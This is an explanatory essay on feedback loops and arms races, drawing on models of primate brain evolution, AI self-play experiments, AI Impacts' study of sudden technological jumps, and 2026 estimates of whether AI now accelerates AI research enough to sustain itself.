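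In the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, rivalry drives a feedback loop in which individuals compete by deceiving and manipulating one another, so as some become more cunning, others must too. Among primates, deception is more frequent in species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. However, *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* questions why anyone would stay in a close-knit group just to be exploited. The main alternative is a cultural loop, in which better learners build a richer culture, which in turn rewards better learners. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* says both hypotheses can produce the self-reinforcing dynamics that rapid brain growth seems to need.

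Gavrilets and Vose (2006) simulated the first hypothesis in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*. In groups of 50 to 150 individuals, males compete for mates using strategies they invent or learn from one another. One set of genes controls how easily a male learns a strategy, and another controls how many strategies his brain can hold. Both abilities start at zero, and both reduce a male's chance of surviving to adulthood.

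In Gavrilets and Vose's model, almost nothing changes for thousands of generations. The ability to learn strategies and the ability to remember them are useless without each other, so any mutation that adds only one is harmful. Eventually both appear together and last long enough for an individual to learn a useful strategy. This starts what they call a "cognitive explosion." More strategies survive, which makes learning and remembering them more valuable, so both abilities spread. The explosion ends when the disadvantages of a larger brain cancel the benefits.

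With realistic settings, the explosion begins after roughly 5,000 to 25,000 generations, and high levels of ability follow within another 5,000 to 10,000. At 25 years per generation, the second period lasts 125,000 to 250,000 years, which is sudden only compared with the rest of evolution.

Rivalry is necessary for this explosion because the strategies have no use except to defeat other males, but reducing its intensity had only a moderate effect. In one set of runs, Gavrilets and Vose cut the number of females that the most successful male could fertilise from 20 to 5. Average brain capacity and learning ability each fell by about 17%, from 57.0 to 47.5 on a scale that ends at 64 and from 0.36 to 0.30 on a scale that ends at 1. Stronger competition also made the explosion start sooner, but population size and the number of genes had larger effects because they determined how soon the necessary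 mutations appeared. Gavrilets and Vose say that their model should not be applied directly to human history and does not explain why only one lineage had such an explosion.

### When competition starts the loop and when it stops it

Markov and Markov simulated a society in which groups compete for a fixed supply of food. Individuals can learn hunting skills, which bring in more food for the whole group, or tricks, which get them a larger share of the group's food. They can also pick up useless habits. A larger memory holds more of all three but needs a larger brain, which means children take more resources to raise.

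In the simplest runs, the whole population is one group and there are no hunting skills to learn. At first no tricks last, because nobody can remember them. Then someone with slightly more memory invents a trick simple enough to remember. People who can copy it do better, so larger memories spread, and more tricks survive to be copied. Brain growth later slows because people do not live long enough to fill a larger memory. Eventually brains shrink, because simple tricks spread faster than complicated ones and a culture made of simple tricks needs less memory.

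Markov and Markov point out that Gavrilets and Vose's model contains the same loop between brains and culture. In both models, rivalry drives the loop by making the tricks worth learning.

They then varied how strongly groups compete. The table shows whether runaway growth began in runs where the ability to learn also had to evolve and required a large increase in brain size.

| Skills available | No competition between groups | Moderate competition | Strong competition |
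|---|---|---|---|
| Tricks only | Yes | In about half the runs | No |
| Hunting only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Tricks only redistribute food within a group. A group of clever tricksters therefore has the burden of large brains but gets no more food, so it loses to groups with smaller brains. Competition between groups does favor learning to hunt better, which brings no benefit without rival groups because everyone's inborn hunting ability is already good enough.

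In this model, competition can push a feedback loop over its threshold, keep it below, or make no difference, depending on what it takes to win. By analogy, rivalry between AI companies should strengthen the loop most when companies win by doing better research. It might weaken the loop if they could win more easily through marketing or lobbying.

Contact between groups also matters, much as spillovers between developers do. In Markov and Markov's simulations, brains and culture generally develop less when nobody moves between groups. But when people move four times as often as in the standard runs, hunting skills stay poor and the results resemble those without competition between groups.

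These results demonstrate a mechanism but do not reconstruct the past. Markov and Markov chose most of the model's parameters arbitrarily and sped up evolution so that it would finish within 70,000 simulated years. Their simulated people cannot improve a skill or build a new one from it, which probably explains why culture slows down in the model but sped up in human history.

### A model without a runaway phase

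González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, tried the harder test of reproducing the actual brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage. The simulated females get energy by using their skills on four kinds of problem: foraging alone, foraging with a partner, outwitting another individual, and joining a partner to outwit another pair. González-Forero varied the mix of problems, how partners' skills combine, and how quickly the returns to learning diminish.

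In González-Forero's simulation, the adult brain evolves from about 0.6 kilograms to a human-sized 1.3 kilograms when most problems are ecological, such as finding food alone, and the returns to learning diminish only weakly. If a new gene takes 500 generations to spread through the population, 300 steps of the simulation correspond to about 3.4 million years. There is no explosion in brain size during that time. The only abrupt change comes from switching all the conditions at once, and González-Forero notes that the real change may have been gradual.

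Rivalry has a much smaller effect in this model. Conflict between individuals can start an arms race in brain size, but because brains consume so much energy, the arms race does not settle at human-sized brains and bodies. Cooperation makes brains smaller, because individuals can rely on their partners' brains and spend less energy growing their own.

González-Forero's result has weaknesses too. The model leaves out culture but assumes weakly diminishing returns, which culture might produce if skilled people could keep learning from what others know. Changing a single setting can also make the modeled brain shrink away. Sterelny (2007), in *Social intelligence, human intelligence and niche construction*, objects to ecological explanations because a changing environment affects many species at once and so cannot explain why only one lineage developed such unusual intelligence. González-Forero's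 model partly avoids this problem because a difficult environment has its full effect only on a species that can keep learning.

It is therefore still unclear whether rivalry caused the growth of the human brain. Learning that keeps bringing benefits seems at least as important. It appears in all three models, and it corresponds to the condition for self-sustaining progress in AI, which is that returns must not diminish too steeply.

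### Neural networks that learn to cooperate and cheat

Researchers can watch an arms race directly in programs that compete with each other. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) evolved populations of 50 small neural networks. Every network played every other one repeatedly in one of two games. The table gives a player's payoff in a single round.

| Outcome for the player | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
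|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Both defect | 2 | 1 |
| Only the player defects | 7 | 8 |
| Only the player cooperates | 1 | 2 |

In the snowdrift game, cooperating with a defector is better than defecting too, so some cooperation survives even between strangers who meet once. A network's success was its average payoff minus a penalty for its size. Some nodes processed the latest payoffs, and others stored information from earlier rounds. Mutations could remove nodes or add them, up to a maximum of 20. McNally and colleagues ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations.

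The networks evolved strategies that nobody had programmed. Many copied their opponent's behaviour but forgave one or two defections. Some cooperated at first to cheat later, and others learned to recognise players that always defected. Larger networks had an advantage when they faced opponents that also adjusted their behaviour, so selection could favour still more intelligence as the population became more intelligent.

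This feedback depended on the game. In the snowdrift game, selection for larger networks rose with the share of tit-for-tat players, which copy their opponent's last move (correlation 0.20). Conditional cooperation is of little use when almost nobody cooperates, and in the prisoner's dilemma the correlation was 0.55 when at least half of all moves were cooperative, but slightly negative when cooperation was rarer.

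The populations went through repeated cycles rather than a single explosion. Clever conditional strategies made cooperation common, which made it safe to cooperate with everyone. Because doing so takes almost no intelligence, simple cooperators spread. Defectors easily exploited them, cooperation collapsed, and the cycle could begin again. An arms race can therefore remove the conditions that sustained it.

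### Self-play

A program that trains against a fixed opponent has little left to learn once it wins every game. In self-play, a program plays against itself or an earlier version of itself, so its opponent improves as it does and the task keeps getting harder. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, because the competition generates a series of tasks that nobody has to design.

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's well-known hide-and-seek experiment, in which two teams played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored when they could see at least one. Neither team scored for touching the objects.

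At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders began to lock the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move. The researchers expected no further strategies, but at around 380 million games the seekers discovered that they could climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, a trick that depended on a quirk of the simulated physics. The hiders responded by locking the boxes as well.

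Competition produced a series of new behaviours, including one that the game's designers had not foreseen. But the discoveries did not come faster over time. The last three before the final defence came after gaps of 75, 10 and 270 million games. The same algorithm trained the players throughout, even as their skill changed.

Later work applies the same idea to language models. In *R-Zero* (2025), Huang, Yu and colleagues made two copies of one model. The first earned rewards for inventing problems at the edge of the second's ability, and the second earned rewards for solving them. The second copy's math scores improved over three rounds. But the system had no outside source of correct answers, so it used the second copy's most common answer to each problem. As the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%.

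Competing programs can also stall by going round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only against its latest opponent can move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning every round of training without getting any better. The usual remedy is to train against many past opponents. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar et al., 2026) applied this to small programs, written by a language model, that fight for control of a simulated computer. Each new program had to defeat its predecessors. Over the rounds, the programs became better at beating human-written opponents they had not trained against, and cycles were less common when each program had to face more of the earlier ones. Separate runs also converged on similar behaviour, so more competition did not keep producing more variety.

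### From arms races to AI research

In all these cases, a rival's improvement makes the task harder, and the harder task favours further improvement. This is closer to Richardson's arms race than to recursive self-improvement. Bigger brains did not make evolution better at producing brains, at least until people began to study the subject, and the hide-and-seek players never worked on the algorithm that trained them.

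The speed of an arms race is a poor guide to loop strength in AI research. Suppose self-play doubles a program's skill at a game in a week. If that skill does not help design the next program, it adds nothing to loop strength. If self-play instead makes a model better at programming or mathematics, the model may improve AI research. The size of that improvement depends on what share of the research is programming or mathematics and on how quickly the research gets harder.

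An experiment could come closer to measuring the loop. Researchers could let one generation of a self-trained system redesign the training of the next, keep the computing power fixed, and record how much the new design improves on the old one. Repeating this over several generations would show whether the gains grow or shrink. A second set of runs without opponents would show how much of the effect came from competition.

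## The historical record of sudden technological advances and arms races

The history of technology offers many more cases than human evolution does, and most of them come with dates and measurements. The largest collection is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI. Its 21 case studies range from pyramids to particle accelerators and cover 38 trends. The researchers found ten events that each put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier course, clearly enough that they called the jump "robust".

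### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts expresses the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, those 200 extra units would have taken 100 years. Five years have passed, so the jump is

200 / 2 − 5 = 95 years.

Jumps of 10 to 100 years count as moderate and longer ones as large. A jump is robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point falls well outside it.

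The answer can depend heavily on the choice of metric. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built, which had barely moved since the pyramids. Among the tallest structures standing at the time, the tower was only 54 years ahead. (It is not one of the ten robust cases.)

The assumed shape of the trend matters just as much. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of British battleships made eleven jumps of more than ten years' expected progress if the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential, but none if it is assumed to be a hyperbola, which accelerates towards a vertical line. The same change of assumption cuts the lead of the *Great Eastern*, a giant passenger ship of the 1850s, from about 400 years ahead of the trend to 11 or 13. Smooth acceleration can therefore look like a series of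 jumps to anyone who expects steadier growth.

### What the base rate is worth

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. This rate is too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that they collected around 90 suggestions from acquaintances, online questions and a bounty, searched Google Images for abrupt graphs, and then kept the cases with usable data. The study may also have missed jumps, because some trends cover only short periods, but AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

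Large, robust jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. At that rate, a trend chosen in advance has about a 2% chance of such a jump within 20 years. Someone who followed 50 such trends over that period should expect to see about one jump. How rare jumps are therefore depends on whether the question is about one particular measure of AI or any measure that might matter.

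Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of any kind, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Neither of the study's AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors, jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress, though the image recognition trend is based on only two years of earlier competition results.

### The ten events

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) discusses the ten events and suggests explanations for several. The table sorts the events by their most likely main cause. "Grace" marks a cause she proposes, and "inferred" marks a classification that goes beyond the sources.

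| Event | What jumped | Years ahead | Likely main cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | 9,000 | New principle | Inferred |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Physical threshold | Inferred |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 | Surge of spending | Inferred |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Surge of spending | Inferred |
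| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Rivalry | Inferred |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Physical threshold | Grace |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | 132 | New principle | Grace |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 | New principle | Grace |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | 500 | Physical threshold | Grace |
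| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 | New principle | Grace |

The most instructive cases are those in which a technology had to reach a threshold before it could cross an ocean. Aeroplanes improved gradually from 1903, but they could not compete with ocean liners until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. If the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to fly that far, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in crossing speed. When planes reached that range in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Missiles had to make an even bigger jump. An unpowered projectile can cross the Atlantic only if it averages about 7,000 knots, far above the speed of any plane in the 1950s. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets gain speed could have predicted this jump. A telegraph cable has a similar threshold,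 since it cannot carry messages across an ocean until it spans the whole distance.

Something like this could happen in AI if systems had to reach a certain level of reliability before anyone could leave a whole research project to them. Years of gradual improvement would then take effect at once, without a feedback loop.

Some of the other classifications are less certain. Djoser's builders were the first to stack six flat-topped tombs into a stone pyramid, and World History Encyclopedia's *The Step Pyramid of Djoser at Saqqara* describes much experimentation along the way, but a pharaoh's wealth must have mattered too. The George Washington Bridge had an unusually slender design based on a new theory. Its flexible stiffening saved nearly $10 million, according to ASCE's *George Washington Bridge*, while Structure magazine's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC* emphasizes the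 public demand for roads and bridges that came with the car. The size of the bridge's jump is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* notes that the trend in bridge spans is not close to linear or exponential.

Grace's best explanation for the *Great Eastern* is that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a gigantic ship would be a good idea. The ship lost money for years before a new owner used it to lay the second telegraph cable. That project had been delayed for eight years after the first cable failed, mostly for lack of support.

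Rivalry was the main cause of only one advance, the Paris Gun, which Germany built in the First World War to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. The gun was inaccurate and its shells were small, so Grace suspects that such a weapon had been feasible for some time but had not seemed worth building. Rivalry also contributed to the missile, the atomic bomb and the flight, which won a newspaper's prize.

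Feedback does not fit as the main cause of any of the ten cases. Ships, guns and bridges do little to speed up the research that improves them. The record therefore shows that technology can jump without a feedback loop, but it cannot show how often a strong loop would produce a jump, because hardly any of the technologies in it carried out the research that improved them.

### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb seems to combine everything in the argument for an intelligence explosion: a critical threshold, a wartime race and a sudden result. The causal links between them need to be examined.

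Researchers in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and by 1939 physicists had begun to think a bomb was plausible. In a small lump of uranium or plutonium, so many neutrons escape through the surface that the chain reaction can't sustain itself, so a bomb needs a critical mass. Well above that mass, the reaction can release a large amount of energy before the material blows itself apart.

Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT per kilogram to twice that of TNT. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram, even counting the weight of the casing. At the old pace of one quadrupling every thousand years, the step from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on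 historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under a different trend.

AI Impacts thinks this jump came mainly from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, though people often attribute it to the chain reaction. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) calculates that materials typically store about 100,000 times as much nuclear energy as chemical energy per kilogram, with nothing in between. She adds that the need for a critical mass ruled out weak early versions. Even if people had known about fission for centuries and spent a little on it each year, they would have gone straight from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones.

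A commenter objected that very weak nuclear weapons are possible, such as the American Davy Crockett, which had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. But its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, so it still released more than 400 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. This supports the view that the energy gap is the main explanation and the critical mass is secondary. For the analogy to hold for AI, there would have to be a large unused reserve of ability beyond the threshold, which a loop strength above 1 does not provide by itself.

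The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars over several years, or roughly 1% of one year's American output. About half of this went on enriching uranium by several methods in parallel, because nobody knew which would work soonest. Grace guesses that the spending made the bomb come earlier but had little effect on its power.

Much of the hurry to build the atomic bomb came from the fear that Germany would build one first. German officials had decided against an all-out effort in 1942, but the Allies were not sure of this until late 1944. By then the American project had its own momentum, and it continued after Germany surrendered. So a race can push one side to a breakthrough even if the other side has stopped competing. Rivalry brought the bomb forward, perhaps by many years, but it did not affect the strength of the chain reaction.

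Wartime pressure may also explain why the first atomic bomb worked so well. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, finds that the first version of a technology is almost always terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph took most of a day to send a 98-word message and soon failed permanently, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing. The bomb is his clearest exception. Its builders needed a usable weapon quickly and had very little material to spare for demonstrations, so they solved many practical problems before the first test. By 1960, some weapons released 1,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the first, a doubling every 18 months.

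### The same bomb, measured in dollars

Explosive power per dollar did not jump in the same way. The table gives AI Impacts' estimates, mostly in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT or its equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, each further bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

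An extra atomic bomb therefore cost somewhat more than the equivalent amount of TNT. If the last row is roughly right, the cost then halved about every 12 years, a large but gradual improvement. These figures are rough because the price of an early bomb is what the pilot told an admiral just before the flight to Nagasaki, and the prices of conventional explosives exclude the other parts of the bomb.

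Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, considers why the two measures behaved so differently. One theory is that people start a project as soon as it becomes slightly worthwhile, which would prevent sudden jumps in cost-effectiveness. This doesn't fit the bomb, because nobody had considered building it and decided to wait for a lower price. She finds it more plausible that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and usually find many small ones. She acknowledges that a broader measure of cost-effectiveness might have jumped, since one plane with an atomic bomb could replace a whole fleet and its crews. For an air force planning an attack, that saving would have mattered more than the price of the explosive.

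### The naval race before 1914

Britain and Germany competed to build battleships in the years before the First World War. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*. It had ten heavy guns, while most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. This sudden advance made Britain's existing fleet look obsolete, so Germany could hope to compete on more equal terms.

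An intense race followed. In 1909 a public panic over German shipbuilding pushed the British government to order eight new ships instead of four. The navy's budget rose from about £32 million in 1908–09 to about £51 million in 1914–15, or 8% a year. The ships improved incrementally. Between the *Dreadnought* and the *Queen Elizabeth* of 1915, the weight of a new British battleship rose from about 18,000 tons to 27,500 (just under 5% a year), the bore of its guns from 12 inches to 15, and its speed from 21 knots to 24. Nothing after 1906 looks like a century of progress at once, though this comparison is less formal than those in AI Impacts' study, whose data on warships stop in 1876.

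Shipyards, armour plants and docks limited how fast either side could build, and Germany had to widen the Kiel Canal before its new battleships could use it. More importantly, although designers learned from experience, a better battleship did not itself help anyone design or build the next one. Each side's ships did provoke the other to build more, as in Richardson's equations. From about 1912 Germany gave priority to its army, and Britain kept its lead.

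Comparing the naval race with the race for the atomic bomb suggests that rivalry mostly determines how soon people discover what a technology can do. A race can lead to a sudden jump if a large one is physically possible, as it was from chemical to nuclear energy, and otherwise it speeds up incremental improvements. These are only two cases, and neither involves a technology that improves its own development, which is the important case for AI.

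### Long-run growth as a feedback loop

For history's best evidence of feedback one has to look at the growth of whole populations. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model with two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: until recently, better technology led to more people instead of richer ones, because populations grew until food ran short again. The second is that each person has the same small chance of inventing something that everyone can use, so more people means faster progress. Together they imply

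growth rate of population = constant × population.

Under this rule, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's toy model of computer speeds, so the curve becomes infinite at a finite date. The Jones-type model has the same self-sustaining loop, with copies of software in place of births.

Kremer found that the rule fitted estimates of world population from a million years ago until the 1960s surprisingly well. He also tested it on regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. If larger populations invent more, the largest region should have been the most advanced when Europeans reconnected them around 1500. As predicted, the landmass of Eurasia and Africa was the most advanced, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. But there were only five regions, and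 they differed in other ways. Jared Diamond, for instance, attributes much of the same pattern to differences in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

Later work supports part of the model. In 2011 Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor found that, in the centuries up to 1500, countries with better technology had denser populations but not much higher incomes, as Malthus would have expected. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a more flexible model, with random shocks, to 12,000 years of world output. His curve also reaches infinity around the middle of this century, although growth in recent decades had been slower than it implied.

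The main weakness in Kremer's evidence is the early data. For most of the period after 10,000 BC, he relied on a population atlas whose compilers called their early figures hypothetical. Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that such figures are too unreliable to show steady acceleration. Even taken at face value, they do not show it very well. The atlas gives a world population of about 5 million in 5000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. Growth averaged 0.07% a year in the first period and 0.06% in the second, even though the second had several times as many people to have ideas. A slow, roughly constant rate after the spread of farming, followed by a much faster one after the industrial revolution, fits the figures about as well as a hyperbola does. On that reading, long-run growth depends on a few rare transitions, much as Hanson thought, and the data give weaker support to a feedback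 loop that was always at work.

The loop also broke, because people who became richer chose to have fewer children. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and calculated, partly in jest, that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%. AI labour could in principle close the loop again. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) is sceptical that this is happening, and cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus which suggest that most conditions for an economic singularity are far from met. It adds that much of the economy is physical, so a machine that took it over would have to do jobs such as cutting hair and soothing crying toddlers.

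### Whether AI should be an exception

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines about a dozen arguments that AI capabilities will jump suddenly near human level and finds none of them convincing. It leaves the question open, however, and describes what would change the assessment of each argument.

AI Impacts responds to the argument for an intelligence explosion by noting that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely go fast enough, for long enough, to dominate anything. Anyone who expects AI's feedback loop to be different needs a reason beyond its existence. Some people expect a jump because developers can copy one AI system onto many computers at once. AI Impacts answers that this is true of all software, and that each new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. It also considers the idea that intelligence might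 rest on one simple algorithm, and replies that people have invented many simple things without causing jumps.

Gradual progress in AI might suddenly make it far more valuable if it crosses a payoff threshold, just as gradual progress in boats can suddenly let people reach the next island. But if people can see a large reward coming, they will spend heavily to reach it early. Suppose a gun that fires at 500 metres a second is worth 100 times as much as a slower one. Manufacturers will build it as soon as it costs a little less than 100 times as much, so its value for money will hardly jump, even if its speed does.

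That answer assumes people see the reward in advance, which the history of the atomic bomb gives reason to doubt. Few physicists saw the bomb's potential until about six years before it was built. Korzekwa also finds that experts usually disagree about what will work until someone makes it work. He adds that a multi-billion-dollar state project might produce a first version of a technology that is advanced enough to be a major global risk.

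The page also starts from an "extremely low" base rate, but it predates the 2020 results. Grace wrote that year that large jumps had turned out to be more common than she had thought, though still not that common. This weakens the case for such a low base rate, but it gives no special reason to expect a jump in AI.

A comment on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* suggests that AI may be more like big ships and buildings than like lasers and nuclear weapons, because new systems are mostly larger versions of existing ones. Builders can scale up a known design whenever someone is willing to pay, so the timing of a jump may depend more on money than on discovery. But large AI projects already attract enormous budgets, so one eccentric investor is less likely to leap ahead as Brunel did.

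The frequency of jumps is an imperfect test of the feedback argument because, as AI Impacts notes, an explosion need not involve a jump. It would be a change in the growth rate, and such changes were common. Grace found at least one sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discovery of YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards. But faster progress would not prove that loop strength had passed 1, because most of the trends that sped up had no self-improving technology behind them.

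AI Impacts says it would take the intelligence explosion more seriously if quantitative models of the feedback loop, based on how its parts relate today, implied very fast growth. Several models now imply such growth under some parameter settings. Whether those settings are realistic depends on how much AI speeds up research, which cannot be inferred from earlier technologies.

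## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a rough calculation of whether AI already improves AI research enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They concluded that it does not yet, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

The calculation measures AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point.

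### The calculation

Loop strength is the product of three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × productivity gain per point × points per unit of algorithmic progress

The return to research, λ/β in the Jones-type model, is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so reaching a given level of capability takes a third as much computing power as it did a year earlier. The research inputs, staff and chips, have also roughly tripled each year. The ratio is therefore ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

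The number of points per unit of algorithmic progress comes from comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them. When computing power grows by a factor of 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms), the score rises by about 6.5 points. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, doubling the algorithms' efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

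With these two values, loop strength reaches 1 when the productivity gain per point is 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare two dates. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool, Claude Code. At that time no study had shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. A year later, Anthropic's staff were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives

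ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point.

Loop strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. At that value, one improvement would lead to about 1.3 further improvements before the effect died out.

### How quickly returns diminish

The answer depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates, and the table shows what each would imply if research inputs still tripled every year and productivity still rose by 9% per point.

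| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Pretraining, the value in the calculation | 3 times | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| All stages of training, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.10 | 1.18 |

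The estimate in the last row puts the loop above its critical value. Estimates for all stages seem more relevant than those for pretraining alone, since developers now get much of their progress from the later stages, but the larger of the two all-stage estimates is nearly three times the smaller. Part of the difficulty is that companies have published little about how much computing power they have used for training since 2024. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of a new model's improvement came from better algorithms rather than a larger training run.

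Research inputs may also have grown faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave out spending on running AI for research because they don't know how large it is, and they suspect it is still small compared with spending on salaries and experiments. Including it would raise the estimated growth of inputs and so lower the estimated return to research.

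Some direct evidence suggests that research done by AI quickly reaches diminishing returns. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. METR interviewed human contributors and estimated that their labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress had almost stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham's explanation is that the agents soon use up the improvements they are able to find.

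The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. They also show only the benefit of spending more on one model. The strength of the feedback loop depends more on what happens when a better model replaces that model, and the better model may find improvements that the last one could not.

### Whether better algorithms need more chips

The two pretraining rows at the top of the table raise a separate problem. If algorithms have improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, some discoveries may be valuable only because training runs keep growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips would then benefit less from better algorithms than the 6.5 in the calculation implies. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capabilities stop improving once algorithms outrun the available computing power, however good the research is.

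They also suggest a more optimistic explanation, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. AI systems that do research could presumably do the same. The historical data cannot show how well this would work, because the leading companies have never had to try it.

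According to an Epoch estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Computing power for experiments is therefore a large input to AI research, but the estimate doesn't show how well extra researchers could make up for a shortage of it. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Labour and computing power replace each other easily in one version but hardly at all in the other, where useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

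The most direct test would be for a company to randomly give some teams more researchers and others more chips, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and suggest asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. If managers expected little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest a bottleneck. Their answers would still be opinions, though managers choose between researchers and computing power every month.

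### How much AI helps researchers

The weakest number in the calculation is the fourfold gain in productivity, which comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. The poll was also about Mythos Preview, while the score Cunningham and colleagues use is for Opus 4.8.

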